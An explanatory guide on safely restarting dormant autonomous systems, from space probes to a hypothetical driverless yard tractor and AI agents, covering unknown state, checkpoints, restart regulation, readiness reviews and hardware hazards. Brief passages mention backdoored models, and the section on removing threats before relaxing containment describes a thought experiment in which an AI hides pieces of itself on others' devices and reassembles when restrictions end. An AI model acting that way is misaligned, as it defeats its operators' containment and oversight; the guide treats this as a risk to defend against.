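# Restarting a dormant autonomous system whose state is unknown

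## What is unknown about a dormant system, and why starting it is dangerous

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person commanding each one. Examples include space probes, driverless trucks and AI agents (programs in which a language model plans a task and operates other software to complete it). Many such systems go unused for long periods, for example because a truck fleet's operator goes bankrupt or a satellite stops transmitting for a reason nobody can find. Anyone who wants to restart the system months or years later has to work out what it will do before switching it on.

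A *dormant system* is one that has stopped doing its job, or stopped responding to its operators, but could start again. A system can be dormant while still running. For example, the communications satellite Galaxy 15 did not respond to commands for months in 2010, though its transmitter stayed on. *Recommissioning* is the process of returning a dormant system to approved service, from the first decision to the last test.

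A system's *state* is everything about it that affects what it does next, including the condition of its hardware, its software, any learned model, its memory, its permissions and its picture of the world. The state is *unknown* when the available records and measurements are not enough to predict what the system will do when it starts. It becomes *known* when someone measures it, or sets it to a chosen value, and can predict what the system will do next. How much someone needs to know depends on the next step. An owner may know enough about a stored truck to charge its battery but not enough to let it drive.

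A *safe state* is a condition in which the system can stay without harming people, property or itself. A system can be safe even when its state is unknown. For example, a truck with its wheels chocked and its battery out is safe even if nobody knows what its software would do. NIST, the US standards agency, combines safe and known in a definition for manufacturing systems. It says a system should fail to a state its designers chose beforehand, because a known safe state helps prevent injury and damage. NIST adds that preserving information about the state makes the restart easier. That is plainly right for a short stoppage, but after a long one the preserved information can also bring an old instruction back into a running machine.

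A *cold start* begins from the initial configuration, with no working memory carried over. To *resume* is to start from a *checkpoint*, a saved copy of working memory that includes unfinished tasks. Resuming avoids repeating work, but the newest checkpoint may be bad. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that saves an approved document, then saves an exploratory edit that fails a required check, and then breaks down. Restoring the latest checkpoint brings back the failed edit. A cold start avoids this problem, but it doesn't repair a corroded brake line or change which of the system's passwords still work, so it does not by itself produce a known state.

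### Six kinds of state, and how each does harm

A dormant system's physical condition can make it dangerous to switch on. Engineers gave up on a set of roll thrusters on Voyager 1, launched in 1977, when two small internal heaters lost power in 2004. *NASA's Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) describes how a team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory brought them back in 2025. The team had to turn the thrusters on before it could try to restart the heaters, and the probe would fire them automatically if its star tracker drifted too far from its guide star. Firing them with the heaters still off could have caused a small explosion. The engineers pointed the tracker as precisely as they could beforehand, and within 20 minutes they saw the heater temperatures rise.

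The installed software and configuration may not be what the owner thinks they are, and may still include code that nobody has used for years. In 2012, Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $400 million in under an hour after a botched update reactivated disused code.

A learned model is the part of a controller that gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from written rules. The owner of a dormant system may not know which version of the model is loaded, what data it was trained on, or whether anyone altered it later. Suppose an operator, in its last week of business, retrained a delivery robot's vision model on a site where all the kerbs were yellow, and kept no record of it. The robot could pass every electrical check and then drive off the pavement on a street with grey kerbs. Worse, somebody may have planted a *backdoor*, which is behaviour that appears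 only when a chosen trigger is present and that ordinary test drives would probably miss.

A system that resumes unfinished tasks can do harm if its memory is missing some of what it did before it stopped. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents that restart from checkpoints and got one to pay the same invoice twice. A person had approved a single payment. The agent sent the money but failed before recording the payment. When it was restored to its checkpoint, it had a valid approval and no record of the payment, so it paid again.

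Permissions can remain active without any record of them. In another example from Wu and colleagues, an agent requests a new *credential*, meaning a password, key or token that lets a system act on other systems, from a cloud service. The agent fails before recording the credential's identifier. After the restart it requests another and manages only the newer one, while the older one stays active and untracked. An owner who listed permissions from the agent's own records would miss the older credential, which needs to be cancelled.

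The system's information about the outside world also stops updating when the system stops. For example, an agent might save an accurate list of the current employees who are allowed to receive sensitive documents. If one of them leaves the company while the agent is dormant, the agent could resume from its checkpoint and send the next document to a former employee.

A switched-off machine with all six unknown can sit for years without hurting anyone, provided that its *stored energy* (whatever remains in batteries, capacitors, springs or pressure after the supply is disconnected) stays where it is. When the power comes on, the six start to interact. The explosion that the Voyager engineers feared required a cold heater, an automatic firing rule and a pointing error, all within the same few minutes. An inspector who looked only at the heaters, or only at the code, would have found a fault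 or a rule but no obvious reason to worry.

### Hibernation, loss of contact and abandonment

How much of this an owner can find out depends largely on how the system stopped. Planned hibernation leaves the owner knowing the most. The European Space Agency (ESA) put its solar-powered comet probe Rosetta into hibernation in June 2011 because its course was taking it towards the orbit of Jupiter. Controllers turned its solar arrays to the Sun and set it spinning once a minute for stability. They left only the computer and several heaters running, according to ESA's *The most important alarm clock in the Solar System*. A timer was set to begin the wake-up at 10:00 GMT on 20 January 2014. The probe then warmed its navigation instruments, stopped spinning and aimed its main antenna at Earth, and two ground stations picked up its signal at 18:18 (ESA, 2014).

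By then Rosetta had put itself into *safe mode*, as planned. In this fallback condition, a spacecraft shuts down whatever it can spare, keeps up temperature control, radio reception and pointing, and waits for instructions from the ground. An onboard fault usually triggers safe mode, but ESA had Rosetta enter it after its long hibernation so that the craft would carry out only basic operations until people had looked at the data.

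After 31 months without contact, Rosetta's controllers still had nearly all of the probe's history. ESA's *Rosetta wide awake as check-up continues* (2014) reports that they could predict its position to within 2,000 km at a distance of 807 million km, and that they had figures from before the hibernation to compare with the new ones. Clark (2014), in *ESA says Rosetta in good shape after 31-month snooze*, reported that one of the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the craft, was misbehaving. Engineers had seen the same behaviour before June 2011, so they could recognise it as an old fault. The onboard computer still surprised them by rebooting itself at the start of the wake-up sequence, which ESA gave as the reason the signal came 18 minutes later than hoped. The operations manager told reporters of the software problems during hibernation, "We had never seen them before."

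When contact with a system is lost, its records end at that moment. MAVEN, a NASA orbiter at Mars, passed behind the planet in December 2025 with all its subsystems working normally, and no signal reached the ground when it came out. Analysts later recovered a fragment of telemetry from recorded radio signals, which showed the craft in safe mode and rotating unusually fast. NASA announced in June 2026 that a review board had judged MAVEN unrecoverable because the rotation had caused its batteries to drain. The root cause was still under investigation. Safe mode is an attempt to reach a safe state, and it can fail, so an owner who knows that a machine is in safe mode knows which program is running but not whether the machine is all right.

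Old records can also be wrong. NASA lost its IMAGE satellite in December 2005, and an amateur astronomer found it transmitting again in January 2018. *Latest Updates from NASA on IMAGE Recovery* (Hatfield, 2018) reports that mission scientists had concluded in 2004 that the A side of the satellite's power unit, one of two duplicate sides, had failed. The revived satellite was running on the A side, and nobody could explain why or what had caused it to reboot. Similarly, engineers had considered the Voyager heaters probably unfixable for two decades. In both cases the records contained a diagnosis that later readers could easily mistake for a measurement.

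By then NASA had declared the IMAGE mission over, and the types of hardware and operating systems in its control centre no longer existed, so engineers had to adapt the old software and databases to modern machines. An abandoned system loses its people and tools as well as its data. ISEE-3, a solar probe that NASA launched in 1978, is the fullest example. In 1999, NASA's deep-space network removed the transmitters that could command it, according to The Planetary Society's *ICE/ISEE-3 to return to an Earth no longer capable of speaking*. When a crowdfunded group set out to revive the probe in 2014, it had to reconstruct the commands from old NASA specifications and send them with a software-defined radio. In the first attempts, one of the probe's two transponders did not respond and the other worked, according to Davis (2014) in *After decades of silence, a vintage spacecraft says hello to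 Earth*. The batteries had died long before. The group knew the probe's position so imprecisely that it could not rule out a crash into the Moon that August.

The boundaries between these categories are not sharp. A closed industrial plant may lose its purpose and staff but keep its paperwork. Palisades, the Michigan nuclear station that shut in 2022 and whose owner later decided to restart it, still had decades of files with its regulator. For any dormant system, it is useful to ask who prepared it to stop. Rosetta had a team and a plan, but very likely no one prepared a machine that a bankrupt firm left in a yard.

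### What an AI controller adds

Almost everything so far also applies to machines without AI. Voyager's computers date from the 1970s, and they too could have fired a thruster without a command from the ground. The difference from an AI system is that Voyager's engineers could read in the programming that drift beyond a limit would cause a firing, so they could keep the drift small.

A learned controller has no such rule to read. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusted until the outputs were good enough. Researchers can identify some of what a network represents, but nobody can work out from a driving model's parameters what it will do at an unfamiliar gate in the rain. The owner can check that the file is identical to the one that ran last year, but beyond that has to run the model and watch what it does.

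An AI controller may also start work without being told to. A forklift with a new battery waits for a driver, but an agent with a queue of jobs may begin the next one as soon as it has power and a connection, even if the person who switched it on only wanted to see whether the screen worked. The agent may also have memory and permissions stored partly on other companies' servers, where someone inspecting the machine won't see them.

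Wu and colleagues point out that an agent's saved state contains judgments and assumptions about the outside world. These hold when the agent saves its checkpoint, but the world then changes, and restoring the state exactly does not make them hold again. In the twelve checkpoint systems they reviewed, they found no general mechanism for rechecking all such outside dependencies on restoring. Their experiments dealt with agents that failed in the middle of a task. A gap of a year and a half gives staff, prices and locks far longer to change, so we should expect more mismatches, though we don't know how many more.

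### An invented example: the yard tractor

A yard tractor is a short, heavy truck that moves trailers around a freight depot. In a hypothetical example, a buyer gets a driverless, battery-electric tractor with air brakes at auction from a bankrupt operator, after 18 months in storage. A learned driving model turns its camera and lidar (laser ranging) data into steering, speed and braking. A language model acts as the dispatcher and decides which trailer to move next. The dispatcher keeps written notes as its memory, a task queue, and credentials for the gate and booking system at its old depot. The buyer wants to use the tractor at a different depot and has not spoken to anyone who ever ran it.

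| Kind of state | What the buyer knows | What the buyer does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Physical condition | Serial number matches the sale papers; the service log ends four months before storage | Battery health; corrosion in brake lines and connectors; whether anyone took parts |
| Software and configuration | A version number on a label in the cab | Whether a later update arrived, or stopped halfway |
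| Learned model | The maker's name and the date on the file | What the old operator's retraining changed, if there was any |
| Memory and unfinished tasks | The brochure describes a notes file and a queue | What is in them; whether the last job finished |
| Permissions | The dispatcher could open a gate and change bookings | Which credentials still work; who else has copies |
| Picture of the world | The tractor carries a map of the old depot | Whether the software would detect that it is somewhere else |

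The buyer's knowledge is mostly about what kind of thing the tractor is. What it will do in the first minute after power-up depends on the right-hand column, and pressing the start button is the worst way to fill that in. The work of recommissioning goes in this order:

1. Decide whether to restart at all, and who may authorise it.
2. Inspect the hardware and the records with the power off.
3. Check the software and the learned model before they run.
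4. Clear old memory, unfinished tasks and live credentials.
5. Isolate the system, then power it up for the first time.
6. Find out its state, or force a known one.
7. Return power and autonomy in stages, as the evidence allows.

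## Deciding whether to restart, and who may authorise it

The owner of a dormant system is rarely obliged to start it, and a machine in a safe state can usually stay there while the owner decides. The owner has four main choices. They can resume the system as found, with its old software and memory, or rebuild it by erasing the storage and installing trusted software on the old hardware. If the system isn't worth running, they can extract its data without ever starting it, or scrap it.

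| Choice | What it settles | What remains unknown or dangerous | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume as found | Nothing | All six kinds of state | Little money at first, but the owner carries the whole risk |
| Rebuild from trusted software | The software, plus the model and memory if the owner replaces those too | Hardware faults; credentials stored elsewhere | Lost evidence and lost learned data |
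| Extract the data, never run | The system will take no further actions | Stored energy; live credentials; anything wrong with the copied data | No working machine |
| Scrap | The system can never start again | Live credentials; stored energy during dismantling | The machine, its data and any evidence are gone |

People often resume a system by accident when they charge its battery to see whether it still works. Resuming can be reasonable for an owner whose records are as good as those of Rosetta's controllers. For anyone else it is risky and hard to undo, because many computers overwrite old logs as they boot.

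Rebuilding is often the right answer for an AI system, but the owner should copy the storage before erasing it. The disk that holds a suspect model may also hold the only record of why the machine stopped, months of useful learning about the site, and the calibration figures that record where each camera points. A rebuild also needs a trusted source for the new software, which may not exist if the maker has closed. Small programs inside components such as the battery controller can survive the erasure.

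Extracting the model or scrapping the tractor also leaves work to do. Any backdoor in the model is copied along with it, so loading the file into another tractor could transfer the problem. Live credentials stay valid after the tractor is crushed, so someone still has to cancel them.

### What an inspection is worth

Putting a dollar value on these choices is crude, but it makes the reasoning easy to check. Suppose the yard tractor in the invented example has a 5% chance of a hidden fault that would cause a $5 million accident. The expected loss from starting it is 0.05 × $5 million = $250,000. An inspection that finds 80% of such faults leaves a 1% chance of a fault that the inspector missed. That cuts the expected loss to $50,000, so the inspection is worth up to $200,000 before subtracting the cost of acting on what it finds.

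To decide between starting the tractor and scrapping it, the buyer also needs to know what a working tractor is worth. Say that it saves $150,000 compared with buying another, that the inspection costs $60,000, and that each fault found costs $50,000 to repair. Scrapping counts as zero. If *p* is the probability of a hidden fault, then on average:

- starting without an inspection is worth $150,000 − $5,000,000*p*;
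- inspecting first is worth $90,000 − $1,040,000*p*, where the last term covers the faults that the inspector misses ($1,000,000*p*) and the repair of those found ($40,000*p*).

| Chance of a hidden fault | Start without inspecting | Inspect, then start | Best choice on these figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $79,600 | Start |
| 5% | −$100,000 | $38,000 | Inspect |
| 10% | −$350,000 | −$14,000 | Scrap |

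Starting the tractor is the best choice if the chance of a fault is below about 1.5%, inspecting it first is best between about 1.5% and 8.7%, and scrapping it is best above that. At 10%, the inspector still finds four out of five faults, but the average cost of missed faults plus the inspector's bill is more than the tractor is worth.

The 5% is made up, and a real buyer would have to make up a figure too, because nobody publishes how often tractors from bankrupt operators turn out to have lethal faults. But the buyer only needs to know whether *p* is below 1.5%, above 8.7% or somewhere in between, and records of similar machines can sometimes put an upper bound on it. By a standard rule of thumb, if *n* similar machines have restarted and none had the fault, one can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 3/*n*. It would take about 200 restarts without the fault to justify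 skipping the inspection, and about 35 to justify inspecting instead of scrapping. The buyer has no such records. The maker might, but 200 tractors that spent the winter in its heated warehouse are weak evidence about one that stood in a yard.

The 80% detection rate is just as doubtful, and it averages over very different faults. An inspector working with the power off might find most corroded brake lines but no altered driving models. If half of the dangerous faults are in the software, and the inspector finds none of those and 80% of the rest, the overall rate falls to 40% and the inspection is worth at most $100,000.

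It is often easier to bound the loss. If the tractor first powers up on jacks, in an empty fenced yard and with no network connection, the worst likely result is a wrecked tractor, which might cost the buyer $40,000. That limit applies even if a fault is certain, so the unknown probability matters much less. However, the limit depends on how well the precautions work. A fence won't stop smoke from a battery fire, and a forgotten mobile data card could reconnect the dispatcher to its old depot.

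The calculation also ignores the fact that the buyer keeps the $150,000 while any injury falls on the person in front of the tractor. On these figures, a buyer who put the risk at 1% would start the machine without inspecting it. The law in several industries does not leave that decision to the owner.

### Rules that require a review before restart

A *readiness review* is a formal check that equipment, people and procedures are fit for startup. The US Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear laboratories and weapons plants, has unusually explicit rules about when a restart needs one. The current version, Order 425.1F, *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Hazard Category 1 and 2*, was approved on 5 August 2026. It covers the two most hazardous of the department's three categories of nuclear facility, but not plants licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, such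 as Palisades.

Under this order a facility needs a review after an extended shutdown, which now means 24 months, after a major modification, or after a department official has shut it down for safety reasons. The threshold for an extended shutdown has grown over the years. The Department of Energy's *DOE O 425.1B* (2000) set it at six months for category 1 facilities and twelve for category 2. The department's *Verification of Readiness to Startup or Restart Nuclear Facilities* (2024) set it at twelve months for all three categories and let officials extend that to eighteen. Slower decay of idle pumps and valves presumably does not explain this increase, so the thresholds are better read as administrative judgements than as measurements of when an idle plant becomes dangerous. Nobody should apply them to trucks or AI agents as if they were such measurements.

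The Department of Energy requires a review before restart even after an idle period shorter than 24 months, such as 18, unless the interruption was short and routine and the operators are following approved procedures. However long it has been idle, a facility does not count as shut down if its owner has kept the safety equipment maintained and working, the staff qualified, the procedures current and the configuration under control, and has a tracked plan for any remaining gaps. This test is more useful than a time limit for other kinds of machine, because it depends on what people did during the idle period. The tractor's buyer cannot show that anyone met any of these conditions.

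Chemical plants in the United States, by contrast, must have a pre-startup safety review only if they are new or have been significantly modified, however long they have been idle. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, sets this rule in 29 CFR 1910.119, its standard for processes that use highly hazardous chemicals. Before the chemicals go in, the employer must confirm that the equipment matches its design, adequate procedures are in place, operators have finished their training and any changes have been properly approved. The rest of the standard still applies to a plant that doesn't need the review. Among other things, the employer must have written procedures for starting up after a maintenance stop or an emergency shutdown, and must correct equipment that is outside its safe limits.

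The European Union's *Directive 2009/104/EC* (2009), which is still in force, requires employers to arrange special inspections of work equipment after events that could make it unsafe. The text published by EU Monitor lists "prolonged periods of inactivity" among those events, along with accidents and modification work. A competent person must carry out the inspection, and the employer must keep the results. The directive does not define "prolonged", but a year and a half in an auction yard would surely qualify.

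Rules on the act of starting are in the EU's new Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which takes over from an older directive on 20 January 2027. Its requirements are for the people who design machines:

- A machine may start only when someone deliberately operates a control meant for that purpose, and the same goes for restarting after any stoppage.
- Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one.
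- The return of electrical power or of a network connection must not make the machine start unexpectedly.
- A supervisor may start an autonomous mobile machine remotely only while able to see, directly or through a device, where it moves and works, and only if its protective devices are operational.

As an exception, a machine in automatic mode may restart without anyone's intervention if this does not create a hazard. An owner who can't predict what the machine will do can't establish that there is no hazard, and so should not rely on the exception. A tractor built before the regulation applied may not have these protections.

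The regulation defines "putting into service" as a machine's first use in the EU, so restarting a second-hand machine unchanged does not count. Someone who makes a substantial modification, however, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. Under both the regulation and OSHA's rule, an owner who replaces suspect control software may therefore face more formal scrutiny than one who restarts the system unchanged. Scrutinising changes is sensible because they do cause accidents, but both rules rest on the assumption that the existing condition is known. The owner of a dormant system should hold a review whether or not anything has been modified.

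### What AI rules leave out

The EU's AI Act covers taking a dangerous system out of use in much more detail than bringing it back. The European Commission's *Article 20* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually the company that developed it, to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system if it breaks the rules. If the company responsible does not act, national authorities can restrict the system or order it off the market, under the provision reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 79*.

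Correcting the system is the closest either article comes to describing a return to service. But neither specifies what evidence should precede that return, who should approve it, or whether a long idle period calls for new tests. Idleness alone does not require a new conformity assessment, though a substantial modification can. If the provider has gone bankrupt, there may be nobody left to carry out the duties in Article 20.

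These duties aren't in force yet either. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, Article 20 starts to apply on 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 20 probably wouldn't cover a driverless yard tractor. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that an amendment in force since July 2026 removed machinery from the direct scope of the Act's high-risk requirements. According to the law firm Freshfields, supporters of the amendment argued that overlapping safety laws would duplicate work and hold back innovation. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* objects that workers can die when an AI safety component fails, and that such components need the strict rules.

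The Commission must reinstate most of the requirements by writing them into the Machinery Regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. The list in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* includes the Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports, but not Article 20. That omission matters less than it seems to, because machinery law has its own provisions on withdrawal and recall. Still, an owner who wants a procedure for restarting an AI system will have to borrow one from another industry.

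### Removing the threat before relaxing containment

Before choosing among the four options, the owner should find out whether somebody stopped the system on purpose. Suppose the tractor's old operator disconnected it from the network because the dispatcher kept sending it through a gate while people were walking there. Disconnecting it solved the problem for 18 months, but the faulty instruction is still in the notes file. A buyer who reconnects the tractor will bring the problem back, and nobody around will remember it.

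Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, makes the same argument about far larger incidents, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly. Containment, such as cutting off networks or computing power, removes a system's means of acting but not the cause of the incident. Restoring those means before removing the cause recreates the situation that existed before containment. Gruetzemacher therefore places a separate stage, threat neutralization, between containment and restoration.

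The work at that stage depends on the cause. In an accidental incident, several AI agents might react to one another faster than people can follow, and disabling the mechanism that lets them coordinate may be enough. Gruetzemacher recommends bringing such systems back in a diagnostic safe mode until someone has verified the repair. A system that is working against its operators is much harder to handle. In one thought experiment, such a system has hidden pieces of itself on other people's devices, with a small program that monitors the news for signs that the restrictions are ending and then reassembles it. A quiet system is therefore not necessarily harmless. In such cases Gruetzemacher would keep every restriction until verification is complete, and notes that replacing the affected infrastructure would give nearly complete confidence.

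The framework's weak point is verification, which it largely leaves out of scope. Gruetzemacher gives good reasons to wait for proof that the threat is gone, but no standard for what would count as proof. An owner who can't name the cause of the original stop, or can't show that the cause is gone, has a strong reason to extract the data or scrap the system rather than restart it.

### Who signs

Under the Department of Energy's order, one named authority approves each restart, and the choice of authority depends partly on why the facility stopped. After an ordinary extended shutdown, a senior official of the contractor that runs the site approves the restart. In 2024 a department official normally had to approve such restarts at the two most hazardous categories of facility, so the new order has loosened this requirement as well as the time limit. If the department ordered the shutdown for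 safety reasons, the department must decide whether to allow the restart. This is a good rule for any system that somebody switched off out of concern. The people who had the concern, or someone with at least their authority, should agree that it no longer applies.

Reviewers need some independence from the work they assess. A manager who has promised the machine by Monday will be tempted to read an ambiguous test as a pass, and to shorten the review when other work runs late. The Department of Energy's *Startup and Restart of Nuclear Facilities* (1995) stated that managers should not use the reviews to confirm their own readiness. They are supposed to be ready before the reviewers arrive. The 2026 order bars contractors' reviewers from assessing work for which they are directly responsible. On the department's own teams, this ban is absolute only for the leader, and other members should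 avoid such conflicts as far as possible.

Independent reviewers tend to know less about the machine than insiders do. The department asks for reviewers who also have technical experience and know the particular facility, but for an abandoned system it may be hard to find anyone with all three qualifications. The bankrupt firm's former mechanics probably know the tractor best. The buyer should interview them and pay them for their time, but have someone else judge their answers.

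A small company could adopt two other features of the department's reviews at almost no cost. Reviewers separate findings that the operator must fix before startup, such as a leaking brake hose, from those that can wait under an agreed plan, such as a cracked cab window. A reviewer who disagrees with the team can also put a minority opinion in the report, where the person who approves the restart will see it.

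The depot manager who needs the tractor should not be the one who approves restarting it. A director could do that, on the advice of an engineer whose fee is the same whether or not the tractor moves. The director should also check what the buyer bought, because an auctioneer can sell a truck without having the right to transfer its software licence, and the sale did not include the old depot's gate. The first approval should cover only an inspection with the power off. Whether to switch the tractor on should be decided separately, after the inspector has reported.

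## Inspecting the hardware and records before applying power

The inspector needs to find out what 18 months in a yard have done to the tractor while preserving the evidence, and these aims can conflict. Cleaning a corroded connector, for example, removes the stain that showed where water got in. The inspector should therefore make the machine safe to touch, work out who has had it and photograph it before handling any parts. Finally, the inspector must copy its storage before the computer boots.

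### Locking out the energy sources

*Lockout* means disconnecting a machine from every energy source and padlocking each disconnect so nobody can restore the supply while someone is working. In the United States, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* sets minimum requirements for servicing any machine that could hurt employees by starting unexpectedly or releasing stored energy.

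Turning off the tractor's main switch doesn't isolate all its energy sources. The tractor has a high-voltage battery for the motor, a low-voltage battery for the computers, a charging socket and tanks of compressed air for the brakes. It may also have a tracking unit with its own small battery, which keeps it transmitting if a thief cuts the cable.

Capacitors in the converter that feeds the motor hold a dangerous charge for some time after the power is disconnected. According to ABB's *Converter modules with electrolytic DC capacitors in the DC link*, electricians should wait five minutes after disconnecting the company's industrial drives, or ten for its wind turbine converters, and then check that the voltage between each power terminal and earth is zero. They should also test a known voltage before and after this check, because a broken tester can also read zero. Another maker's capacitors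 may take longer to discharge, so the inspector should rely on the measured voltage rather than the waiting time.

Lockout separates the main battery from the rest of the tractor, but its cells stay live, and only someone qualified to work on high-voltage vehicles should open the pack. On most air-braked trucks, strong springs apply the parking brakes when the air pressure drops, so draining the tanks should lock the wheels. The inspector should chock the wheels first, in case a corroded brake doesn't hold. The springs stay under load after the tanks are drained and can kill a mechanic who opens a brake chamber without restraining them.

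### What was in the standby reboiler at Williams Geismar

The contents of idle equipment may not match the records. In June 2013, an explosion at the Williams chemical plant in Geismar, Louisiana, killed two workers, and 167 people reported injuries, according to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016).

The vessel that exploded was a reboiler, which uses hot water to heat the liquid in a distillation column. The plant originally ran its two reboilers together, with an open path from each to the pressure relief valves on top of the column. In 2001, Williams added shut-off valves so that one reboiler could run while the other was kept clean on standby. Closing those valves cut the standby reboiler off from its pressure relief.

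Workers serviced Reboiler B in February 2012, reportedly filled it with nitrogen at about 50 pounds per square inch (psi), and closed a single valve on each side. Over the next 16 months, liquid propane got in. A valve may have leaked, or someone may have opened one by mistake. Nobody noticed because the vessel had no pressure gauge, which would have shown at least 124 psi.

On 13 June 2013, the flow of hot water through the working reboiler dropped, and a supervisor went to look for the cause. The CSB concluded that the supervisor probably opened the hot-water valves on Reboiler B, but could not establish why. The propane expanded inside the closed vessel, which had a working limit of 300 psi. The vessel burst about three minutes later, at a pressure of at least 674 psi.

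Williams had known about the missing pressure relief for years. In 2006, its hazard reviewers recommended locking open at least one valve on each reboiler. Staff marked this "Complete" in January 2010, although they had locked open a valve only on the reboiler in use. In 2011, the next reviewers relied on that entry and listed locked-open valves on both reboilers as a safeguard without checking them. An outside engineer had also warned Williams by email in 2008, but the company assumed its existing plan would deal with the problem.

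The inspector should check service log entries such as "drained", "disconnected" and "complete" against the tractor itself. The CSB points out that closed valves like these leak, and that a *blind*, a metal plate inserted in the pipe, isolates idle equipment better. The equivalent on the tractor is to unplug a cable instead of relying on a switch.

Part of the problem was that Reboiler B was not in use but had not been properly taken out of service. The CSB recommended that the American Petroleum Institute, which writes standards for the industry, define "standby" and "out-of-service" and specify the pressure relief each requires.

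### Who has held the system, and what they changed

A custody record lists everyone who has had control of the system since it last worked normally, when they had it, and what they did to it. For the tractor, the list probably includes the bankrupt operator, whoever managed the bankruptcy, a haulage firm and the auction house. The inspector should ask each of them whether they charged the tractor, moved it, connected it to a network or removed parts, and whether they know why it stopped working.

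Their answers will leave gaps, which the record should show. An entry such as "March to July: location unknown, keys unaccounted for" identifies a period in which anyone could have opened the cab. Some claims can be checked independently. If the auctioneer says that nobody switched the tractor on, the maker's servers may show whether it connected during the sale.

From now on, the inspector should also log everyone who handles the tractor or its parts. Numbered seals on the cab and the computer housing help, because a broken seal shows that somebody has been inside. They can't show whether anyone went inside during the 18 months before the inspector fitted them.

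Before dismantling anything, the inspector should photograph every switch position, cable, connector and serial number, because nobody can tell where the last operator left a switch once someone has moved it. The inspector then compares the serial numbers with the maker's build list, if the maker is still in business, and looks for missing parts and for anything that doesn't belong, such as a second modem or a memory stick behind the dashboard. If somebody removed one of a vehicle's four lidar units for resale, the driving software may start up with no lidar coverage on one side.

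### Batteries that short when recharged

A lithium-ion battery slowly loses charge in storage, and loses it faster if a device is still drawing on it. The battery's protection circuit switches it off at between 2.2 and 2.9 volts per cell, according to Battery University's *How to Awaken a Sleeping Li-ion*, but the cells keep discharging themselves. If the voltage falls far enough, the copper foil in the negative electrode begins to dissolve. The copper can settle elsewhere in the cell and form bridges that short it internally. Thiagarajan (2025) notes that copper plating out during the next charge has in some cases led to temperatures above 150 °C. A battery that showed no problems in storage may therefore overheat when it is charged.

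Battery University advises against reviving any cell that has spent a week or longer below 1.5 volts. The website promotes Cadex chargers and gives no data for that threshold, but the advice is cautious and inexpensive to follow.

Laboratory work suggests that the worst damage occurs when a cell is discharged past empty. In *Studies on the deposition of copper in lithium-ion batteries*, Langner, Sieber and Acker (2021) discharged single cells to about 0 volts, opened them and found no copper deposits. When they wired a nearly empty cell in series with a fuller one, the fuller cell kept pushing current through the emptier one and drove its voltage below zero. Copper appeared in the liquid electrolyte at −1.2 volts and as solid deposits at −1.77 volts. In *Mechanism of the entire overdischarge process and overdischarge-induced internal short circuit*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2016) detected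 internal shorts after forcing out roughly 12% more charge than the cells normally hold.

These tests were short compared with 18 months in a yard, so they don't establish that a cell can safely sit near zero for months. Langner and colleagues also cite a study that found copper compounds in cells discharged below 0.5 volts without any reversal, though those compounds did not conduct.

The tractor's battery has many cells in series. If a standby circuit kept drawing on the pack, the stronger cells could have driven the weakest one below zero volts while the pack's total voltage still looked plausible. The inspector should measure every cell, or the smallest group the wiring allows, and nobody should charge the pack if any reading is below the manufacturer's limit. Normal readings don't fully rule out an earlier over-discharge, because somebody may have recharged the pack since, which is another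 reason to ask the auctioneer about charging.

Some over-discharged batteries recover. Cadex tested 294 phone batteries that customers had returned under warranty and restored 91% of them to at least 80% of capacity. Of the batteries tested, 30% had been inactive and needed a boost. But most phones use a single cell, so there are no other cells in series to drive its voltage below zero, and a phone battery fire is much smaller than a tractor battery fire.

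### Capacitors that need time

The electrolytic capacitors in a motor converter use a very thin oxide layer as insulation. This layer deteriorates when a capacitor goes without voltage for a long time, and full voltage can then drive a damaging current through the capacitor. *Re-forming* rebuilds the layer by applying voltage under controlled conditions before the capacitor returns to normal use.

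ABB requires re-forming the capacitors in its converters after a year or more without power. At 18 months, this takes only 30 minutes with the power on and no load. After two or three years, depending on the model, an electrician has to use an external circuit that limits the current. Schneider Electric's *How long can a Process Drive be stored without being powered up* recommends powering stored drives for an hour at least once a year. If nobody has done this, it recommends restoring the capacitors before starting the motor.

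Re-forming the converter's capacitors has to wait for the first power-up, but the inspector should plan for it now. The tractor's controller might start the motor ten minutes into the procedure, so someone needs to disconnect the controller from the converter beforehand. If the converter's maker is unknown, the age limits are too, so the gentler external circuit is safer.

### Seized valves and blocked sensors in stored aircraft

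Airlines parked thousands of aircraft in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and their return to service showed that idle machines can develop faults even when professionals maintain them under strict rules. That July, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order for older Boeing 737s after four aircraft had each lost power in one engine because an air valve had stuck open. The order covered about 2,000 aircraft, according to Fox Business' *FAA issues emergency directive on 2,000 Boeing 737 NG, Classic planes*.

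The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2020-16-51* (2020) explains that corrosion during storage can make the valve stick. The valve may still open normally at takeoff power but fail to close when the pilots reduce power to descend. The engine then stalls and will not restart. An aircraft could lose both engines this way, since both have the same valve and have stood in the same weather. A successful takeoff was therefore poor evidence that the valve was sound, and a short test drive could be equally poor evidence about the tractor's brakes.

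The FAA counted an aircraft as stored after seven consecutive days without flying. Before the next flight, mechanics had to turn the valve's flaps by hand at least three times and check that they swung freely from closed to fully open under gravity alone. They also had to measure a clearance of at least 0.004 inches (about 0.1 mm) in two places. If the valve passed, they then looked for cracks, loose bushings and signs of rubbing. Visible corrosion alone was not a reason to replace a valve that moved freely and had enough clearance.

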